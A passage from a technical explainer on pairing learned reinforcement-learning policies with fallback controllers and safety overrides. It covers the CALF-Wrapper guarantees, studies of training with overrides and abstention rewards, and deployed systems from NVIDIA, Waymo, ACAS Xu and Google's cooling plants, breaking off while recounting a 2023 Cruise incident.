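5. If the result is lower than that but $U < p\lambda^t$, use the learned policy anyway and leave $v^\dagger$ unchanged.
6. In all remaining cases, use the fallback policy and leave $v^\dagger$ unchanged.

The table shows five steps of an invented run with ν = 5, p = 0.9 and λ = 0.99, in which a gust hits the drone just before the last step.

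| Step | Stored best value | Critic value now | Chance of trusting the learned policy anyway | Random number | Policy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −200 | −200 | 0.900 | 0.35 | Learned, by chance |
| 1 | −200 | −196 | 0.891 | 0.95 | Fallback |
| 2 | −200 | −193 | 0.882 | 0.97 | Learned, because the value is 7 above the stored best |
| 3 | −193 | −190 | 0.873 | 0.90 | Fallback |
| 4 | −193 | −240 | 0.865 | 0.20 | Learned, by chance |

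The stored value never falls, so after the gust the critic rule will not select the learned policy again until the critic value reaches −188. This works like hysteresis with a return threshold that rises after every successful return. The random rule keeps small dips in the critic's estimate from excluding a good policy too early. But it does not depend on the state, so early in a run it will usually select the learned policy even right after a gust.

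### Why the fallback eventually runs alone

The main theorem assumes that the critic's output has an upper limit and that the fallback policy approaches the goal set from every starting state with probability at least 1 − ε. Under these assumptions, the combined controller also approaches the goal set from every starting state with at least that probability.

The proof counts the learned actions. Each time the critic rule selects the learned policy, the stored value rises by at least ν. If it starts at −200 and cannot exceed 0, steps of 5 allow at most 200/5 = 40 such selections. The random rule adds an expected number of at most

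$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.9 \times 0.99^t = \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.99} = 90.$$

The expected total is therefore at most 130. A count with a finite expectation is finite with probability 1, so every run has a last learned action, after which the fallback acts alone. The fallback works from every state, including the one in which the learned policy left the machine.

The remaining difficulty is that nobody can tell at the time which learned action is the last, and the runs in which no more follow might be unusually likely to fail. Malaniya and colleagues therefore consider a fixed step k. From any state at that step, the fallback fails with probability at most ε, so the probability that a run uses only the fallback from step k onwards and still fails is also at most ε. As k grows, this covers all runs.

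The critic can be inaccurate, even badly wrong in unfamiliar states, as long as its output has an upper limit. In tasks where every reward is zero or negative, the controller can set this limit by replacing any positive estimate with zero.

The count limits how often the learned policy acts but not when. With the numbers above, there is a 99.6 per cent chance that the random rule selects nothing after step 1,000, but the last selection by the critic rule could come much later. A second theorem gives a time limit under further assumptions, including a known rate at which the fallback approaches the goal. Suppose the fallback needs 50 uninterrupted steps to get close enough. In the worst case, the learned actions are spread out so that they interrupt it as often as possible. Allowing for 40 critic selections and treating the first 1,000 steps as possibly all learned, the bound guarantees 50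 consecutive fallback steps only within

$$(40 + 1{,}000 + 1) \times 50 = 52{,}050$$

steps. At 20 steps a second, that is 43 minutes.

The second theorem also requires engineers to turn off the random rule wherever the critic value is below its starting value, which limits how far the learned policy can move the machine. The published program leaves the rule on everywhere by default.

### Results in four simulated tasks

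Malaniya and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum that has to swing upright, a cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it, an underwater vehicle and a wheeled robot. The underwater vehicle has to reach an opening at the surface, preferably without crossing a contaminated zone. The robot has to reach a goal and earns a bonus for catching a moving treasure first. The fallbacks for these two tasks steer straight for the goal, so they ignore the contamination and the treasure.

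For each task, they took the learned policy from early, middle and late in training. They also tested six settings of the random rule. They recommend the one called Guarded, which starts with p = 1 and lets the chance shrink so that the random rule alone would give the learned policy about 10 per cent of an episode's steps.

The comparison with constrained training used networks trained with an extra penalty for failing to reach the goal. The penalty kept rising while the estimated failure rate was above 5 per cent. These networks act without a fallback. The table gives the average return, which is the total reward in an episode, and shows in brackets the percentage of 100 runs that reached the goal. Returns closer to zero are better.

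| Task | Learned policy | Learned policy alone | Fallback alone | CALF-Wrapper, Guarded | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Weak | −1,096 (0%) | −373 (100%) | −376 (100%) | −1,148 (0%) |
| Pendulum | Well trained | −341 (77%) | −373 (100%) | −203 (100%) | −274 (100%) |
| Cart and pole | Weak | −1,156 (8%) | −763 (100%) | −614 (100%) | −1,119 (97%) |
| Cart and pole | Well trained | −625 (92%) | −763 (100%) | −481 (100%) | −557 (100%) |
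| Underwater vehicle | Weak | −5,824 (5%) | −660 (100%) | −1,889 (100%) | −6,460 (1%) |
| Underwater vehicle | Well trained | −539 (100%) | −660 (100%) | −498 (100%) | −577 (100%) |

With well-trained policies, the combination had the best average return in all three tasks. It did significantly better, in the statistical sense, than both of its component policies for the pendulum and the underwater vehicle, but not for the cart. In the treasure task, its average return was 33, compared with −30 for the fallback alone and about 33 for the learned policy alone. Constrained training scored lower there and reached the goal in 99 per cent of runs.

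In the pendulum task, the learned policy made this difference while choosing only about 15 per cent of the actions, or 31 of the 200 in an episode. The fallback chose the rest partly because the rule always uses it inside the goal set. A plausible explanation for the gain is that the learned policy improved the swing-up, after which the fallback kept the pendulum upright.

A weak learned policy can make the combination much worse than the fallback alone. The underwater vehicle still reached the opening every time, but its average return fell from −660 to −1,889, a loss that the goal-reaching rate doesn't show. Across all four tasks and six settings, adding a weak policy to the fallback significantly improved the return in one of 24 comparisons and significantly reduced it in 15. Adding a well-trained policy improved the return in 23 of the 24.

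Relying more on the learned policy also reduced the goal-reaching rate. With the weak pendulum policy, the rate fell from 100 per cent under the Guarded setting to 12 per cent when the random rule gave the learned policy at least 70 per cent of the steps, and to 2 per cent when it gave at least 95 per cent. These results are consistent with the theorem, which applies to runs without a time limit. The setting that relies most on the learned policy allows about 1,900 expected random selections before the fallback takes over permanently, but a pendulum episode has only 200 steps.

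Even under the Guarded setting, the theorem does not explain why every run succeeded in time. Malaniya and colleagues set ν to the difference between the largest and smallest reward inside the goal set, which is 0.0155 for the pendulum. With that value, a critic that started at −200 could trigger up to 12,900 learned actions, so the success within 200 steps is an experimental result. The 100 successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. The tests also used learned policies from only one training run per task, so they do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

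Another set of tests added random noise to the critic, with a standard deviation of 2, 20 or 200 times ν. The random rule was turned off, so the learned policy could act only through the critic rule. All runs still reached the goal, and the returns changed little at the two lower levels. At the highest level, the underwater vehicle's average return fell from −560 to −658 and the robot's from 23 to −22, close to what their fallbacks achieve alone.

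The way the algorithm stores value estimates may explain this. If noise briefly raises an estimate from −50 to −2, the controller stores −2. With ν = 5, no later value can be high enough for the critic rule to select the learned policy again, because values cannot exceed zero. Such errors reduce performance but leave the fallback in control.

The highest noise level is less extreme than "200 times" sounds, because ν is small. In the underwater task it amounts to 8 points, while a whole episode scores about −560. The noise was also independent from step to step, so it did not test a critic that consistently overrates one unfamiliar region. Such a critic's estimates could rise steadily as the learned policy steers the machine further into that region.

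### Violations on the way and fallbacks that do not always work

A system can reach its goal eventually and still be unsafe along the way. In the drone example, the fallback brings the drone to rest from any state, so the theorem applies. But 90 learned actions at ten a second are enough for six outward swings of 1.5 seconds each. If those actions came at the worst times, they could make the drone about 17 times faster before the fallback slowed it down, and it could hit any wall near the mark.

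The second theorem limits the distance from the goal, but only loosely. If the expected distance never exceeds Δ, the probability of straying further than R at some point in T steps is at most

$$(T+1)\,\frac{\Delta}{R}.$$

With Δ = 2 metres and 1,000 steps, this bound falls to 5 per cent only at a distance of 40 kilometres. Malaniya and colleagues prove a firm limit on the distance for fallbacks that meet a stricter condition, but this limit still doesn't account for obstacles.

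The same problem appears in the underwater experiments, where the fallback reaches the opening by going straight through the contaminated zone and those runs count as successes. The first version of the paper by Malaniya and colleagues, from May 2025, described the choice between the two policies as a balance between performance and safety. The later version states that the goal-reaching rates do not measure constraint violations and that the method does not prevent collisions.

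The other demanding assumption is that the fallback works from every state. In the cart task's final tests, the simulated track has no ends, so the fallback always has room to recover. On a real track, the learned policy could get the cart moving so fast near an end that no controller could stop it in time. Even if this happened rarely, the theorem would not apply.

The method also works better for tasks that end than for continuous operation. If the tank's controller made one decision an hour with the settings above, the learned policy would act for at most 130 hours on average, or less than six days, and the hand-built rule would run the pump from then on. Engineers could restart the algorithm every morning to keep using the learned policy. But each restart resets the stored value and the random chance, so the total number of learned actions would no longer be finite and the proof would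 not cover the whole period.

The theorem still holds when an engineer combines CALF-Wrapper with a safety override, provided that the override only replaces learned actions with those of the same fallback policy. This can only reduce the number of learned actions, so the fallback still runs alone in the end. The fallback must then both reach the goal from every state and avoid violations whenever the override hands over to it. The underwater vehicle's fallback meets only the first requirement, because it steers through the contaminated zone.

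## Training with the fallback in place

Malaniya and colleagues attached CALF-Wrapper to policies that had trained without a fallback. Engineers can also run the fallback and the override during training, so that the policy trains under the conditions it will operate in. This protects a physical machine while the policy learns. But it complicates the training data, because whenever the fallback acts, the reward results from an action that the learned policy did not choose.

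### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Action stored when the fallback acts | Source of the stored reward | States visited in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback added at deployment | None, because the fallback never acts | The learned action | Violations and the states before them, but none that the fallback leads to |
| Fallback active in training | The learned action or the fallback's | The fallback's action | Mostly recoverable states, including those the fallback leads to |
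| Fallback active, with a penalty | The learned action | The fallback's action, minus the penalty | The same at first, then fewer near the boundary |
| Fallback as one of the policy's actions | "Fall back" | The fallback's result or a fixed reward | Whatever the policy's choices lead to, including violations |

Suppose the tank is at 65 cubic metres, the learned policy chooses "run", and the override turns the pump off instead. The hour earns 0.25 on average and the level falls to about 55. If the training program stores "run" as the action, "run" and "off" have the same recorded reward and fall in level, so training does not favour "off". If someone later removes the override, the policy may run the pump and risk an overflow.

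If the program stores "off", it credits the reward to the action actually taken, but the data contain no hour of running the pump at 65. The policy's estimate for "run" at 65 then comes from data at lower levels, where running is a good choice, so the policy may keep proposing "run".

Penalizing interventions separates the two actions. With a penalty of 0.1 per intervention, "run" averages 0.15 and "off" 0.25. A very large penalty can make the policy too cautious while it is still exploring. If it tries "run" at random in one hour out of ten at high levels, a penalty of 10 lowers the reward there by an average of 1 point an hour. That is the most the policy can earn from good water pressure, so it would learn to keep the tank low.

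Adding the fallback only at deployment avoids these problems, since every action stored during training is paired with its own consequences. This is practical mainly in simulation, where an overflow does no damage. The policy and fallback together will also reach states that the policy never practised in. For example, a driving policy whose simulator ended every run at a collision has never had to pull away after an emergency stop. Retraining the policy also changes the states in which the fallback takes over, so a fallback trained on those states, like the fallbacks in VAPS, may need retraining too.

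### Reliance on the override

A policy relies on the override if it behaves safely only while the override is active. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 policies to find out when this happens (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, 2022). They had rerun earlier comparisons of safe training methods and found that almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once every method had equal starting conditions and tuning.

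Their simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They trained each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, override and recording method with ten random seeds, then tested each finished policy 100 times, with and without the override. In the docking tasks, the spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and must come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres a second. The override enforces a speed limit that tightens on approach, from about 0.41 metres a second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres.

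The table gives the results for two-dimensional docking with PPO, a common training algorithm that learns from the current policy's actions. The override switched to a backup controller at a predefined boundary.

| Training | Docked, override on | Docked, override off | Steps breaking the speed limits, override off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No override, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 of 759 |
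| Override, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Override, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 of 703 |
| Override, fallback's action stored | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

The policies trained with an unpenalised override dock almost as often when it is off, but they break the speed limits in two-thirds of their steps, compared with half for policies that had no protection in training. They had no reason to learn to slow down, because the override did it for them. A test for reliance on the override therefore has to count violations as well as completed tasks.

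The penalty removes nearly all the violations whether or not the override is active in training. The override may have helped the policies learn to dock, since 89 per cent of penalised runs succeeded with it and 68 per cent without it. However, two failed policies out of ten would be enough to produce that gap.

A penalty does not always prevent reliance. Hamilton and colleagues also used an override that simulates the backup controller from the predicted next state to determine whether to intervene. In two-dimensional docking, turning this override off cut the success rate from 92 to 34 per cent for unpenalised policies and from 73 to 46 per cent for penalised ones. In three dimensions, the penalised policies docked equally well without it. They conclude that training with an override always carries a risk of reliance, and that whether reliance develops depends partly on the random seed.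 They did not vary the size of the penalty.

They recommend training without an override and penalising violations if violations can safely occur during training, and otherwise training with an override and a penalty. The evidence for this is stronger for PPO than for SAC, the other algorithm they tested, which can also learn from actions that its current policy did not choose. In two-dimensional docking with the predefined boundary, SAC succeeded in at most 6 per cent of runs under any arrangement, probably in part because the rewards had been chosen for PPO.

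*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a larger benefit from the override. Removing both the override and its penalty roughly doubled one measure of deviation in a cart-and-pole task, from 2.95 to 5.81, and tripled it for a simulated drone, from 2.33 to 6.99. Because the two were removed together, the comparison cannot separate their effects. In a pendulum task, when the policy chose only the control input and not how long to hold it, the override acted in 80.6 per cent of steps, so a conventional controller supplied most of the control inputs.

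### Ending the recorded run at an intervention

In Hamilton and colleagues' arrangement, the run continues after a penalty, and the policy still gets credit for the rewards that follow. If those rewards are large, a small penalty may not discourage interventions. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, avoid this with a method called SAILR. When the override acts, the training program stores the learned action with a reward of −1 and ends the recorded run, although the machine continues under the fallback. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the policy always does better by choosing an action that the override allows.

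SAILR's override compares the learned action with the fallback instead of applying a fixed limit to the total risk. It acts if

$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

where μ is the fallback policy, $\bar Q$ estimates the discounted probability of a violation if the fallback takes over after the first action, and η is a threshold. If a violation is certain whatever the machine does, the difference is zero and the override stays inactive. With a threshold of at least zero, at least one action in every state passes this test, because the least risky action can never be riskier than the fallback's. This matters because if no action passed, a policy might accept the penalty in exchange for rewards collected earlier.

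SAILR aims to produce a policy that can run without the override, which is useful if the override needs a slow planner that is available only during training. For such a policy $\hat\pi$, Wagener and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \;\le\; \bar Q(d_0,\mu) + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon.$$

The probability on the left is discounted. The first term on the right is the fallback's estimated risk from the starting states $d_0$, σ allows for estimates that are too low, and ε is how far the policy falls short of the best possible return in the modified training problem. The fallback has to be safe only from the starting states.

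This bound is useful only when η and ε are very small. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of η = 0.01 adds 1 to the bound, which makes it useless, while a threshold of 0.0001 adds 0.01. To keep ε below 0.05, training must come within 0.05 points of the best return in a problem where returns can reach 100, and an engineer could hardly confirm this for a neural network.

Wagener and colleagues report that in simulated robot tasks, their method led to far fewer violations during training than standard constrained methods did, and that the final policies ran safely without the override. These results support the method better than the bound does.

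### Too little experience near the boundary

An override keeps the policy away from dangerous states, but some of the best routes may pass through them. Wagener and colleagues bound the resulting loss compared with any other policy $\pi^\ast$:

$$V^{\pi^\ast} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^\ast) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $P(\pi^\ast)$ is the discounted probability that $\pi^\ast$ would trigger the override. With γ = 0.99, a probability of 5 per cent permits a loss of 10 points out of a possible 100. SAILR can refine its risk estimate as data accumulate, and a more accurate estimate can reduce the loss by removing unnecessary interventions.

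SAILR also gives the learned policy no data from the states that follow an intervention, because the recorded run stops there. If engineers keep the override in operation and let it hand control back, the policy may resume in states it never trained on.

Hamilton and colleagues found that training with overrides that switched to a backup controller at the last moment led to better final policies than training with filters that made small corrections earlier. They attribute this to the wider range of actions the policy could try before the switch.

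In the pendulum task, storing the fallback's action and leaving the rejected action out of the data worked much better with SAC than with PPO. SAC's policies kept the pendulum upright for all 200 steps even without the override. PPO's policies needed about 28 interventions per run, and without the override they lasted only 65 steps on average. A likely reason is that PPO's updates assume the current policy chose the stored actions, which is false when the fallback chose them.

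If the program has a model of the process, it can store both actions, the fallback's with the real result and the learned one with a simulated result. For the tank at 65 cubic metres, the data would contain a real hour with the pump off and a simulated hour with it on, which would occasionally include an overflow. Phan and colleagues introduced this method for retraining policies, and Hamilton and colleagues list it as future work. It gives the policy experience beyond the boundary without risking the machine, but the simulated results are only as accurate as the model.

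Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, go the other way and accept having no data on unsafe states. A hand-built policy with some randomness collects all the data, so the learned policy never controls the machine during training. Ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, can greatly overrate actions that are absent from the data. Lim and colleagues therefore weight each action by how often the hand-built policy takes it. With r as the reward and s′ as the next state, the target for each estimate is

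$$y = r + \gamma\lambda \ln \sum_{a} \tilde\pi_b(a \mid s')\, e^{Q(s',a)/\lambda}.$$

The learned policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\tilde\pi_b(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$. The term $\tilde\pi_b$ is the hand-built policy, adjusted to give every action a nonzero probability, and λ sets how closely the learned policy must follow it.

Suppose the tank's hand-built policy never runs the pump at 65 cubic metres, and the adjustment gives "run" a probability of 0.5 per cent there. With λ = 1, the learned policy would still run the pump half the time if its estimate for "run" were 5.3 points higher than for "off". The weighting makes this mistake less likely but does not rule it out. The method also assumes, without proof, that the hand-built policy keeps to safe states.

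Lim and colleagues tested the method on a small icy grid with holes and on a cart balancing a pole. On the grid, the hand-built policy never moved into a hole. The learned policy reached the goal more often than the hand-built one, and training was faster and steadier than with ordinary Q-learning on the same kind of data. For the cart, they trained a network to imitate a conventional controller and counted any tilt beyond 9 degrees as unsafe. The learned policy usually kept the pole closer to upright than other methods with similar returns. The most restricted versions performed poorly, which Lim and colleagues attribute to an inaccurate estimate of the policy that collected the data. Both tasks are simple, and hand-building a policy that is safe yet varied enough to learn from would be much harder for a car.

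### A fixed reward for falling back

The fourth arrangement lets the policy decide when to fall back. The policy receives a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c, a number between 0 and 1, for falling back. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, its average reward is q, so the best policy attempts the task when q exceeds c and falls back otherwise. With c = 0.4, it attempts any task with a better than 40 per cent chance of success.

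Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that training often fails to find this policy. They began with a small neural network that moves through a maze on a 15 by 15 grid. Every maze has a route to the goal within the 50-step limit, but the route is hard to find. A passage that is always clear leads to a safe square, which serves as the fallback. Hitting a wall or running out of steps counts as an error.

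The network was trained with RLOO, a standard method that compares several attempts at the same maze and makes the better ones more likely. With c = 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square and made many errors. With c = 0.2, it still succeeded some of the time but soon stopped improving. With every tested value of 0.3 or higher, it quickly learned to go to the safe square every time and never reached the goal again.

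These thresholds reflect the network's ability at the start of training, when it solved roughly 20 per cent of the mazes. At that point, attempting the average maze was better than taking a fallback worth 0.1 but worse than taking one worth 0.3. The network presumably learned to prefer whichever option was better on average before it could tell easy mazes from hard ones or get better at solving them. A fallback reward of 0.4 may suit a trained policy that solves most mazes, but using it from the start of training prevents the network from reaching that level.

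Once the network almost always falls back, training can hardly change it. If $p_F$ is the probability of falling back, Arora and colleagues prove that the size of the training update is at most

$$G\,(1 - p_F),$$

where G is a constant. At 99.9 per cent, the update is at most a thousandth of G. With 64 attempts per maze, about 94 per cent of the groups would consist entirely of fallbacks, leaving RLOO nothing to compare. Rewarding the network for more random behaviour did not help either.

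### Training on the logarithm of success

Arora and colleagues replace the average reward with

$$J = (1-c)\log p_S + c\,\log(1 - p_E),$$

where $p_S$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success and error. They call the method GracefulRL. The logarithm of $p_S$ falls without limit as success becomes rare, so even a small increase in a tiny success probability is worth a lot.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 0.1 per cent of attempts and falls back in the rest, with c = 0.4. If the policy has one adjustable score for each outcome, training on the average reward pushes up the score for success with a strength of only 0.0006. Training on J pushes it up with a strength of 0.6, which is a thousand times as strong.

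Training must estimate this from a limited number of attempts, and a group of attempts with no successes contains no information about how to succeed. With c = 0.8, GracefulRL itself collapsed into always falling back when it used 16 or 32 attempts per maze, but not with 64. With enough attempts, it succeeded more often, with a lower error rate, than the alternatives, including one that kept adjusting the fallback reward to the current success rate.

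The new objective also changes which policy is best. Suppose further training cannot improve q, the chance that an attempt at some task succeeds, and the policy can choose only the share a of occasions on which it attempts it. J is then highest at

$$a = \min\left(1,\; \frac{1-c}{1-q}\right).$$

With c = 0.8, the policy attempts every task that it can solve at least 80 per cent of the time, which also maximises the average reward. But when a task has a 10 per cent chance of success, the policy attempts it 22 per cent of the time and fails 20 per cent of the time, whereas always falling back would maximise the average reward. This may be acceptable for a maths problem, but a machine that can cause irreversible damage would still need a separate override.

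### Results on language tasks

Arora and colleagues then trained language models to solve maths problems or answer "I don't know", which was the fallback. They varied c during training and added a matching instruction to each problem, ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On problems from the AIME competition, the most cautious instruction reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent but lowered its success rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

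The comparison makes the reduction look larger than it might otherwise, because the 79.1 per cent comes from the same model when told to guess. Since at most 20.9 per cent of its answers were right under that instruction, at most 17.8 per cent were right under the cautious one. About a third of the answers it gave under the cautious instruction were therefore still wrong.

GracefulRL gave more correct answers, at lower error rates, than a model that reports its confidence and answers only above a threshold, an approach that resembles a separate coverage test. For the smaller of the two models tested, however, the competing method produced only three different confidence values, so the threshold could separate its answers only coarsely.

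Choosing to fall back is itself a learned action, so it may fail on unfamiliar problems. On questions from other fields, many of them unanswerable, the model with the cautious instruction scored 0.677 for abstaining in the right places, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of similar size. The skill partly carried over, but not well enough to replace a separate test.

Minesweeper is closer to a control problem, because each move is irreversible and affects the next decision. The model uncovers squares on a grid and loses if it hits a mine. Completing the grid counts as success, and reaching the end without completing the grid or hitting a mine counts as a fallback.

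| Training method | Fallback reward c | Success | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for falling back | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

With c = 0.5, the model made about a third as many errors and completed more of the 500 test puzzles. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to stay safe led it to positions from which it could finish more easily. Without a reward for falling back, the model made errors much more often towards the end of the game, when a risky move was often the only way to earn any reward.

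## Fallbacks in deployed vehicles, aircraft and plants

Companies already run cars and cooling plants that combine learned policies with fallbacks, and engineers have proposed a similar design for aircraft. The companies publish few thresholds or error rates. Recall filings and accident investigations contain more detail, because they record what the machine detected and did when something went wrong.

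### The minimal risk condition

A fallback in an automated car should bring it to what engineers call the minimal risk condition. The 2021 edition of J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving published by the engineering society SAE International, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car needs to reach this condition when a failure affects its driving or when it leaves its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions the system is meant for. People write down this coverage boundary in advance.

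J3016 also assigns responsibility for the fallback. At level 2, a driver constantly supervises the system. At level 3, a person takes over when the system signals them to. At level 4, which includes robotaxis, the system has to reach the minimal risk condition without help.

The standard doesn't specify the manoeuvre, so a car may stop in its lane or move out of traffic first. Braking hard from 30 metres a second takes 5 seconds, as calculated earlier. A gentle stop at 2 metres per second squared takes 15 seconds and 225 metres. A car in the middle lane also needs time to cross to the hard shoulder, and it has to steer and detect other traffic throughout. A car that has lost its cameras may therefore have to stop in its lane, while one that has only reached the edge of its domain can look for a better place.

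"Minimal" means only that the risk is lower than if the trip continued. A car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway can meet this definition and still be in serious danger.

### NVIDIA's two driving stacks

A driving stack is the software that turns sensor readings into steering and braking commands. In its safety report on autonomous vehicles, NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software to carmakers, distinguishes two ways to build one. The conventional way uses separate components to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. In end-to-end driving, a single large model turns sensor input into a planned path.

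At the CES trade fair in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described how the Mercedes-Benz CLA combines an end-to-end model, called Alpamayo, with a conventional stack. An evaluator judges whether Alpamayo can handle the current situation with confidence. If not, the conventional stack drives. This is close to the completed controller's rule, with the evaluator as the coverage test and the conventional stack as a hand-built fallback policy, although conventional stacks usually contain neural networks for detecting objects.

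Huang did not explain how the evaluator measures confidence, at what level it switches, or how often. Without these details, nobody outside the company can estimate how often it switches unnecessarily or fails to switch when it should. The CLA went on sale as a level 2 car, so the driver remains responsible when both stacks fail.

According to the safety report, NVIDIA is still researching one possible trigger. It would use models that predict how a traffic scene will develop to separate anomalies that require fail-safe behaviour from those the car can ignore. Zhang's electricity-network tests showed why this matters, since simple detectors recognised unusual states well but could hardly tell harmful ones from harmless ones.

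The company also recommends diversity in computers, sensors and software. Two stacks provide diversity in software, but if both use the same cameras, a dirty lens can cause errors in both.

### Waymo's check on each planned path

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to take over. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate on-board validation layer that can override the driving software. When the software proposes a trajectory (a planned path with its speeds), the layer checks it against physical limits and traffic laws, and overrides it if it would break a limit or risk a collision.

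Waymo's validation layer resembles a shield, but it is partly learned, so it lacks the guarantee of a shield computed from a complete model. Waymo describes it as an AI-based system that uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Some of its checks can still be very reliable. For example, whether a car can stop within 40 metres can be calculated from its speed and the grip of the road. Checking for closed lanes is harder, because the software first has to recognise that a row of cones closes the lane.

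Waymo describes the layer as independent but does not say whether it detects objects and signs itself or receives them from the driving software. If it receives them, it will also miss any closure that the driving software misses. The description includes no thresholds or intervention rates, and Waymo does not say in it what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory.

Waymo's cars can also request help from remote workers, who answer questions or suggest a route while the car's software continues to drive. The Waymo Critic searches the millions of miles the fleet drives each week for undesirable behaviour, and Waymo uses it to improve the software. Despite its name, it is not a value estimate that triggers a fallback.

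### A neural network with a lookup table behind it

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones that recommends manoeuvres based on the positions and speeds of the drone and a nearby aircraft. Its designers assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary manoeuvres, used these to compute the recommendations in advance, and stored the results in large lookup tables.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied an early version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It had five recommendations: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its lookup tables took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's certified computers. A set of 45 small neural networks trained to reproduce the tables needed only about 3 megabytes, but did not match them exactly. Katz and colleagues proved that the networks had some of the properties they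 tested, but found inputs for which other properties failed.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) propose a hybrid in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They keep the neural networks and add a safety net that contains part of the original tables. Before the system flies, a verification program examines small regions of the state space and tries to prove that the network's recommendations are consistent with the table throughout each region. Let K be the union of the regions where the proof succeeds, N(s) the network's recommendation and T(s) the table's. The hybrid then follows

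$$\pi(s) = \begin{cases} N(s) & \text{if } s \in K, \\ T(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At run time, the controller only has to look up whether the current region is in K. This coverage test needs no novelty-score threshold, and if the proofs are correct, it never accepts a region where the network contradicts the table.

The memory saved depends on how often the proof fails. If u is the share of the table that the system has to keep, the hybrid needs roughly

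$$M = M_N + u\,M_T,$$

where $M_N$ and $M_T$ are the sizes of the networks and the full table. With networks of 3 megabytes and a table of 2,000, keeping a tenth of the table requires about 203 megabytes in total. That is a tenth of the original size but nearly 70 times the size of the networks alone. Regions where the recommendation changes from left to right are probably among the hardest to verify, because a network that places this boundary slightly differently gives the opposite advice nearby.

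Few learned policies could use this design, because it needs a fallback that already gives good advice in every state. Here the neural network only saves memory. Switching is also less risky than it was for the hovering drone, because the network and the table represent the same policy.

The proof shows that the hybrid agrees with the table, but not that it is safe. If the sensors report the other aircraft in the wrong place, the network and the table will recommend the same wrong turn. Damour and colleagues offer the hybrid as a step towards certification, and their results do not come from aircraft in service. The industry standard for ACAS Xu, DO-386, is based on the tables.

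### Returning a cooling plant to its rules

Google put a learned controller in charge of cooling at several of its data centres. DeepMind and Google described the system in August 2018, in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. An earlier version only made recommendations, which operators carried out, but the later version acts directly, within limits the operators set.

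Every five minutes, the controller collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the controller discards settings for which its confidence is low. In symbols, it chooses

$$a^\ast = \arg\min_{a}\; \hat E(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \in C(s) \;\text{ and }\; \sigma(s,a) \le u,$$

where $\hat E$ is the predicted energy use, C(s) the settings that satisfy the operators' constraints, σ the uncertainty of the prediction and u its limit. Suppose one setting has a predicted demand of 900 kilowatts but high uncertainty, while another has a predicted demand of 950 with low uncertainty. The controller discards the first and chooses the second, even though the first might save more.

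The cloud software then sends the chosen settings to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints. This second check still works if the cloud software has a fault or an outdated list of limits. If the learned controller violates a safety constraint, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also end learned control at any time, which returns the plant to its existing rules and heuristics. The system makes these transfers gradually to avoid sudden changes in the plant.

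Falling back to rules suits cooling better than driving. The rules ran the plant before the neural networks did, so operators knew how the rules behaved. A large plant's temperature also changes slowly enough that a decision every five minutes is sufficient, and a person usually has time to intervene. The main drawback of returning to the rules is higher energy use.

According to the companies, energy savings relative to the plants' earlier performance rose from about 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent after nine months, as the controller collected more data. The companies deliberately kept the controller within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, and acknowledged that this reduced the possible savings. The figures do not include how often the rules had to take over.

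*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) later reported smaller savings of about 9 and 13 per cent at two commercial sites.

### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour.

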